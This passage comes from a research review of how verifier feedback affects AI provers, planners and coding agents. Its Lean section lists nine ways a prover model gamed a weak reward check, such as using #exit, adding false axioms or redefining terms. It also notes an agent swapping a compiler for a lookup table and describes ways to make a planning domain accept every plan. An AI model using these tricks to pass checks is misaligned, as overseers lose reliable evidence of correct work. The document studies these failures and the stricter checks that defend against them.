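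Vamshi and Yang attribute the incomplete proofs to the bug described above, but their example suggests that some of the false proofs may also have passed because the evaluation looked for the word `sorry` in the source text, where `apply?` doesn't put it. Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15.0, in which Zhu's original example does produce a warning. In the false proof they print, the theorem exists and `#print axioms` lists `sorryAx`, whereas the original bug left no theorem.

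### Nine ways to fool a weak check

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan's LongCat Team, 2026), a report on a 560-billion-parameter model, gives the clearest record of hacking during a prover's training. Unlike DeepSeek's prover, this model could compile a draft during reinforcement learning, read Lean's response and revise. Around step 80, the share of its proofs that passed jumped.

The team traced the surge to its checks. These confirmed that the file compiled and that the target theorem had the right wording, but the model could change everything else in the file. Provers need some of this freedom, because long proofs often require extra lemmas and definitions. The model had used it to cheat in nine ways:

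- replacing the theorem with a trivial one of the same name
- using `#exit` to stop Lean before it reached the theorem
- adding a false axiom and deriving the theorem from it
- changing Lean's syntax or macros to avoid the normal checks
- marking code as `unsafe` so that a proof could rely on itself
- adding a global variable that carried a contradictory assumption
- redefining a concept used in the problem, such as powers
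- supplying a false rule for a standard relation, such as divisibility
- changing a definition that came with the problem

Both tricks change a theorem's meaning without changing its wording. The team illustrates them on a 2025 Putnam problem about the divisors of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. One line of Lean can declare that every number divides every other, which makes the problem easy. If the problem file had defined 2025 separately under the name `year`, a prover could redefine `year` as 15, and the difference would always be zero.

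To catch these tricks, the team wrote a parser that converts Lean code into a syntax tree, which represents the code's structure, and compares the proof's tree with the original problem's. The team added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. The table compares results on 1,024 training problems for the model that continued with the old reward and the one trained with the repaired reward.

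| Check | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Theorem also has the right wording | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Proof also passes the syntax-tree check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

Under the old reward, 713 of the 999 proofs that passed the first two checks failed the third, or 71%. Under the repaired reward, 203 of 702 did, or 29%. The model may still have been cheating after 16 steps of corrected training, or the parser may have rejected some legitimate proofs. A much higher share of proofs passed all three checks under the repaired reward, so the old reward had also reduced the model's real performance.

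The old check accepted a redefined term whether or not the model had read an error message. But Lean's messages may have helped the model get more complicated tricks to compile, such as those that change Lean's syntax. The team did not train a version of the model without the messages, so we don't know how much the messages helped, if at all.

### How much error messages help honest proofs

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* also compares proving with and without compiler feedback. Both modes had a budget of 32 attempts per problem, and in the feedback mode each call to Lean counted against that budget. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B has a similar mode, called self-correction, in which it uses Lean's errors to revise failed proofs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

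| Benchmark | LongCat, no feedback | LongCat, with feedback | Goedel, no correction | Goedel, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 84.4 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| MathOlympiadBench | 16.9 | 27.5 | 16.7 | 20.3 |
| PutnamBench | 4.9 | 10.4 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| ProofNet | 19.9 | 36.1 | 22.0 | – |
| ProverBench | 49.9 | 57.9 | 53.2 | – |

Compiler feedback improved every available score, more than doubling LongCat's score on PutnamBench and nearly doubling it on ProofNet. The LongCat team also rejected altered theorems in this evaluation, so the gain is unlikely to come from the tricks above. But a model that gets feedback can also build on its earlier draft, so the error text may not explain the whole gain. Neither comparison tests a model that can revise its draft but is told only that it failed.

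Vamshi and Yang's results suggest that some of the benefit comes from organising the attempts well. They tested Prover Agent, which gives the model Lean's error messages, on miniF2F with 260 attempts per problem. With Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, Prover Agent solved 86.2% of problems, compared with 84.7% for independent sampling and 87.1% for their own search without error messages, both with 256 attempts. With the small DeepSeek model, the figures were 81.7%, 78.2% and 82.6%, in the same order. Prover Agent and their search both beat sampling, and their search did slightly better. These two methods also differ in how they break a problem into steps, so the comparison doesn't show that the error messages were useless.

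Results from different studies are harder to compare. Vamshi and Yang cite a measurement in which Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 90% of miniF2F with one version of Lean's mathematics library and 80% with a later one. Research groups therefore have a reason to keep using an old version, as DeepSeek did, but this also keeps its bugs.

### What a strict check looks for

`#print axioms` would expose a false axiom or a hidden `sorry`, but it would miss a redefined term, because a new definition adds no assumption. Comparing the theorem's wording would also miss it. A strict check must also compare the definitions the theorem uses and confirm that the theorem is present.

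Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, combines these steps. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EUREKA*, use it in a public proving service and describe the procedure:

1. Build the original file and the submitted file separately.
2. Confirm that the theorem and everything its statement refers to are unchanged.
3. Reject any remaining `sorry` and any axiom other than Lean's three standard ones.
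4. Run the proof through the kernel again.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the `apply?` bug among the problems that Comparator does not address. But this procedure should catch it, since a theorem missing from the compiled file can't match the original or go through the kernel.

A strict check also rejects some harmless proofs. The tactic `native_decide` proves a claim by compiling and running a program, and adds an axiom that the result is correct. The proof then depends on the whole compiler, and known compiler bugs have led to proofs of `False`, so Comparator rejects proofs that use the tactic. A sample proof outline in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* uses `native_decide` to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. The model would have to prove that fact another way, and error messages could help it do so.

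Comparator can't check whether the original Lean statement was right. It would accept a proof that exploits contradictory assumptions, like the one for `mathd_algebra_275`, so people still have to check the translation from ordinary mathematics into Lean.

### Detailed feedback with a strict check

The agent in *EUREKA* gets very detailed feedback. It can test single steps in Lean and see what remains to be proved, and if Comparator rejects its final file, the next attempt can start from a report explaining why. The agent cannot alter Comparator, which runs outside the agent's container and receives only the submitted file. The agent used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without special training, and Comparator accepted its proofs for 670 of 672 PutnamBench problems.

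Ganguly and colleagues later refuted twelve of the benchmark statements, most of them conditions that a program was supposed to satisfy, so those tasks had been impossible. The agent had been told that each statement was provable and that it should continue until a proof passed. It had a reason to cheat and plenty of feedback, but Comparator accepted none of its attempts. The study counts only accepted proofs, so it doesn't show how often the agent tried to cheat.

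In Lean, the quality of the check has mattered more than the detail of the feedback. The small DeepSeek model learned to exploit a flawed check after training on pass/fail reward alone. The LongCat model, which could read compiler output, produced many more valid proofs after its team fixed the reward. The *EUREKA* agent could read both Lean's errors and the reasons for a rejection, but it faced a strict check and got no false statement accepted.

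This doesn't settle whether more detailed feedback speeds up hacking when the check is weak. Researchers could test this by training a prover with LongCat's original reward, varying only the feedback message as in the experiment proposed earlier for code, and counting the cheats with Comparator. The result might not apply to software tests, where a failure message can contain some of the expected answers.

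## How much does detailed feedback help in planning and in honest coding?

Withholding detailed feedback from a model makes sense only if the exploits this prevents matter more than the correct work lost. Planning is a good place to measure how much detail helps because a plan validator, like Lean's kernel, accepts only outputs that meet the formal statement. If more plans are accepted when feedback is detailed, then more plans are correct.

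In the best-known planning task, GPT-4 solved far more problems when feedback identified the step that failed than when it indicated only that the plan was wrong. Such detail made little difference in several other tasks, and its benefit in coding varies with the model.

### How a validator checks a plan

In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time to build a required arrangement. Researchers write such tasks in PDDL, a formal language for planning. A PDDL domain lists the possible actions and each action's preconditions and effects.

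| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table, nothing is on x, the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Stack x on y | The hand holds x, nothing is on y | x is on y, the hand is empty |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y, nothing is on x, the hand is empty | The hand holds x, nothing is on y |

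A problem adds a starting state and a goal. One example in *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) starts with blocks a, b and c on the table, and the goal is to have a on b and b on c. A correct plan is to pick up b, stack it on c, pick up a and stack it on b.

VAL, the standard validator for PDDL, simulates a plan from the starting state, checking each action's preconditions, applying its effects, and checking the goal at the end. If the plan is invalid, VAL names the first action whose preconditions fail, as *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) explains.

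Suppose a model proposes this plan for the three blocks:

1. Stack a on b.
2. Pick up b.
3. Stack b on c.

The plan never picks up a, and it covers b before moving it.

| Level of feedback | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing, and the plan is final |
| Pass/fail | The plan is invalid |
| First error | Step 1 fails because the hand is not holding a |
| All errors | Step 1 fails because the hand is not holding a, and step 2 fails because a is on b |

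The last message treats step 1 as if it had worked, since otherwise nothing would be on b.

After the first error message, the model might add "pick up a" at the start. The new plan then fails when it tries to pick up b, which is now under a. To succeed, the model has to build the tower from the bottom, but the message doesn't include that information. The step where a plan fails can be different from the step that needs to change.

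None of these messages helps a model cheat, because a plan answers only one problem and VAL checks it on that problem, so there are no untested inputs on which it could fail. In the leap-year example, by contrast, a special case for 2000 passes the test but leaves 2400 wrong.

### GPT-4 in Blocksworld

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld problems. With one attempt and no feedback, GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 problems. In each of the other three conditions, it had 50 problems and up to 15 attempts at each, with feedback from the plan validator VAL between attempts. It solved 37 (74%) with pass/fail feedback, 43 (86%) when told the first error, and 43 when told all the errors. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the amount of feedback had little influence.

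The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. The number of unsolved problems fell from 13 to 7 when the feedback identified the first error. If the detail had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 21% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The approximate 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from −4 to +28 percentage points, so the data are also consistent with a large benefit.

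A year later, in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) ran every condition on 100 problems. They also added a control in which GPT-4 received the same prompt, without feedback or its earlier attempts, up to 15 or 25 times until the verifier accepted an answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in Blocksworld and three other tasks.

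| Task | One attempt | Pass/fail | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |

In Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score by 27 points over pass/fail feedback, with an approximate confidence interval of 15 to 39. It also beat 25 fresh attempts by 15 points, so the gain did not come just from trying again. Stechly and colleagues describe "very little difference" between the levels of feedback, which is true only of the last three tasks. The two papers share two authors and report the same score for one attempt, so the second is better seen as an extension of the first than as an independent replication.

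Pass/fail feedback, by contrast, did no better than fresh attempts. GPT-4 solved 60% of the Blocksworld problems when it could see its rejected plans and 68% when it started over each time, a difference that could be due to chance. Fresh attempts also take less compute, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure.

The other tasks suggest why detail sometimes fails to help. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. Knowing that a wrong expression equals 12 gives the player little help in finding a correct one. In graph colouring, connected points must have different colours, and fixing one clash can create another.

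Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld, but unrelated words replace the names of the actions and conditions. For example, the action "succumb" might require "pain". Error messages that use these words are logically as precise as those in Blocksworld, yet GPT-4 solved only 8% of the problems with them. Precise messages apparently help only if the model understands the task well enough to act on them.

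### Results from newer models

GPT-4 is more than three years old. Newer studies use different tasks and give mixed results, so they don't show whether current models would still gain as much in Blocksworld.

*Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) tested models that can read images on spatial puzzles. All the feedback conditions started from the same first answers. The models solved 36.1% of the puzzles with pass/fail feedback and 35.4% when they were also told the type of error and the cells where it occurred. Three image frames raised this to 39.6%, while five fresh attempts without feedback reached 36.5%. At about 40,000 tokens per puzzle, fresh attempts and image feedback did about equally well, at 40.6% and 39.1%.

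The models did use the images. Their first revisions removed the original fault in 175 of 417 cases, compared with 70 for fresh attempts. But only 43 of those revisions solved the puzzle. The other 132 failed somewhere else, as in the block example when the model adds "pick up a" and then can't lift b.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) reports a benefit from detailed feedback. In one example from a text adventure game, a model plans to open a chest that is already open. The basic message shows only which command failed. A fuller message quotes the command and lists the commands the game would accept at that point, including the one to take the required object from the chest. This gives away part of the answer, but it is harmless because taking the object is a legitimate step towards the goal.

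*Governance Records as Supervision* (Salas, 2026) separates the effect of reading detailed feedback from the effect of training on it. The model had to repair workflows so that they included certain steps, in a permitted order and with permitted tools. Given one attempt, Qwen3-14B repaired 31 of 144 workflows when told exactly which checks had failed, and 35 when told only that the workflow was invalid.

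Salas then trained two versions on correct workflows, with either detailed messages or bare verdicts in the training prompts.

| Messages during training | Repaired with details, out of 144 | Repaired with verdict only, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31 | 35 |
| Detailed | 139 | 115 |
| Verdict only | 133 | 136 |

The version trained with detailed feedback and the version trained with bare verdicts both improved greatly, so most of the improvement came from seeing correct workflows. The version trained with details had come to rely on them and did worse when they were missing, while the version trained with bare verdicts did well with or without them.

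A model can also learn a lot from a sound verifier's pass/fail verdicts alone. In a separate experiment, Salas let Qwen3-14B reason at length about Blocksworld problems and kept 24 plans that VAL accepted. Before training on these plans, the model produced valid plans for 1 of 80 new problems when it answered without lengthy reasoning. After training, it did so for 57, with VAL again judging validity. Eight repetitions of the training gave scores between 45 and 70.

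### Where a planning task could still have a loophole

Every plan VAL accepts obeys the rules of the given domain and reaches the stated goal, so any loophole must lie in the domain, the goal or the software around VAL.

For example, suppose the domain omits the rule that a block must have nothing on it before the hand can pick it up. A model could then stack block a on block b, pick up b with a still on top, and stack b on block c. VAL would accept the plan, although a real robot might drop both blocks.

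The goal can also be incomplete. VAL would accept a plan that picks up c and puts it down fifty times before building the tower, because the goal doesn't require a short plan. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* checks plan length separately, against the shortest plan another program can find.

Salas describes a software fault in a preliminary evaluation. VAL could not start because a library was missing, and the evaluation program recorded each crash as an invalid plan. Salas withdrew the results and rescored the same answers. This fault rejected good plans, but if the program had treated crashes as passes, it would have accepted every plan.

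Replacing VAL with a weaker verifier shows how much VAL's soundness matters. When Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 check its own plans, it approved 92 of its 100 final plans, but 38 of those 92 (41%) were invalid. This happened even though there was no limit on how detailed GPT-4's feedback could be.

The risk is greater when a language model writes the domain, because the model then controls the rules used to check plans. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026), a model turns a plain-language description into a PDDL domain. One feedback method uses VAL to test whether plans that are valid in the true domain also work in the new one. If an action can't run or a plan doesn't reach its goal, the model receives the error and revises the domain.

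A model could satisfy this check by making the domain far too permissive:

1. Delete every precondition, so that any action can run at any time.
2. Delete every effect that makes a fact false, so that no action undoes anything.
3. Keep every effect that makes a fact true.

Each known plan would still run, and it would still reach its goal if the goal only requires certain facts to be true, as in Blocksworld. But the invalid three-step plan above would also pass, as would stacking a on b and b on c without picking up either block. Testing only valid plans can't expose this, because a permissive domain accepts all of them. The check would also need plans that should fail, or it could solve problems in the new domain and test the resulting plans in the true one.

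This is a weakness of that kind of check, and it doesn't show that any language model has exploited it.

### Which coding models benefit

Coding tests are less complete than VAL, but studies of ordinary coding show what models could lose if developers withheld detailed feedback. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write control programs for simulated devices. One program had to turn a pump on when a tank's level fell below 30, turn it off above 80, and leave it unchanged in between. A hidden evaluator then ran the program in simulation.

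The study compared four conditions. In the first, the agent submitted once and had no tools for testing its program. In the second, it submitted once but could first write its own tests and run the program. In the other two, it could submit repeatedly within an hour, and it received either the pass/fail result or details of the failed hidden tests. Each figure is the number of successes in 15 runs, three on each of five tasks.

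| Model | No test tools | Own tests | Pass/fail from hidden tests | Details from hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, since both allow repeated submissions. Detailed feedback seemed to help the three larger Qwen models. It made no visible difference to gpt-5.4, which already passed nearly everything, or to the 2B model, which usually failed to submit any program.

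These differences are only suggestive. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that 15 runs per condition could reliably detect only differences of roughly 45 percentage points or more. Together, the five Qwen models succeeded in 31 of 75 runs with detailed feedback and 21 of 75 with pass/fail feedback. Even if the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time.

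The same tests supplied the detailed feedback and decided whether a program had succeeded. A program that special-cased a reported failure would therefore have counted as a success, so some of the apparent benefit could come from gaming the tests.

*FLARE* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by using public tests for feedback and hidden tests for the final score. Its feedback also includes an unusual detail, a prediction of which line is most likely to be wrong. A small separate model makes this prediction from the program and the probabilities the language model gave each piece of it. The language model then revises the program up to five times. In a check on 100 failed programs, the first prediction was correct 67% of the time.

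Yao and colleagues tested each kind of feedback with GPT-4o-mini on two sets of coding problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Feedback | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 44.0 | 36.2 |
| Test results only | 50.3 | 53.8 |
| Suspicious line only | 50.9 | 50.4 |
| Both | 54.9 | 58.5 |

Adding the suspicious line to the test results raised scores by 4.6 points on LiveCodeBench and 4.7 on BigCodeBench. The gains rose to 6.9 and 10.2 points when the system tried ten revisions at each step, each aimed at a different line. Some of that larger gain may come from variety among the revisions, since the version without suspicious lines could not vary its revisions this way.

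FLARE helped a stronger model more than a weaker one. On LiveCodeBench, its version with one revision per step beat Self-Debugging, a method that uses test results and the model's own explanation of its code, by 11.4 points for GLM-5.1 but by only 1.7 for the much weaker Qwen3-8B. The suspicious line is not the only difference between the two methods. Still, the result is consistent with those for Mystery Blocksworld and the smallest Qwen model. Detailed feedback helps a model when it makes mistakes it can fix.

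Knowing which line to fix often isn't enough. Yao and colleagues examined 418 programs that were still wrong at the end. In 253 of them, the model could not work out the necessary algorithm or reasoning, and in another 88 it had misunderstood the task.

### When summaries of the detail don't help

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of feedback for an agent that improves harnesses, the code around a language model that prepares its prompts and processes its answers. The agent saw either scores alone, scores with summaries written by a model, or full records of each run. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) reports a similar comparison for its own version of the system. Both papers used text classification, and the table shows the accuracy of the harnesses.

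| What the agent saw | Lee and colleagues, median | Lee and colleagues, best | Mukherjee and Tanjim, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 34.6 | 41.3 | 41.0 |
| Scores and summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 | 34.9 |
| Full records | 50.0 | 56.7 | 57.0 |

Mukherjee and Tanjim suggest that summaries hurt because they hide which call to the language model went wrong. But their figure for summaries is identical to the median in the original study, while their other two figures are close to that study's best scores. If they mixed the two measures by mistake, the 6.1-point drop is exaggerated. In the original study, summaries lowered the best score by 2.6 points and left the median almost unchanged, so it is safer to conclude only that summaries didn't help.

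Full records helped a great deal in that one task, but Mukherjee and Tanjim found a much smaller effect across ten tasks. Their agent averaged 53.9% on ordinary skills whether it saw full records or a single number. Its safety score, which rewards refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, was 78.1% with the records and 75.4% without them. These results come from held-out examples. The 57.0% was the best score during the search, so it could partly reflect fitting to examples the agent had seen.

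Lee and colleagues expect little fitting of that kind, because coding models tend to write coherent algorithms instead of hard-coding answers. But the Codex agent replaced its C compiler with a lookup table, so this tendency can fail, especially when a search keeps whichever version scores best.

### What would withholding detail cost?

In Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 27 fewer problems in every 100 when it got only pass/fail feedback than when it got detailed feedback. The gap fell to 15 if GPT-4 could make 25 fresh attempts instead. Withholding detailed feedback did not measurably hurt gpt-5.4 on the embedded tasks, partly because the agent could run its program and produce detailed feedback of its own. In ImpossibleBench, however, agents solved fewer ordinary issues when the tests were hidden.

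Replacing detailed feedback with more attempts is safe only when the verifier is sound. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a wrong program that the tests accept. After 15 attempts, there is a 14% chance that the tests have accepted a wrong program. VAL is sound, so it would reject every wrong plan however many attempts the model made.

With weaker tests, developers could withhold only the details that describe the tests, such as failing inputs and expected outputs. FLARE's suspicious line contains nothing from the tests, because the small model predicts it from the program alone. Removing the test results and keeping the suspicious line lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 4 points on LiveCodeBench and 8 on BigCodeBench. It is unclear whether this also reduced the number of wrong programs that passed the public tests, because Yao and colleagues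 give only final scores on hidden tests.
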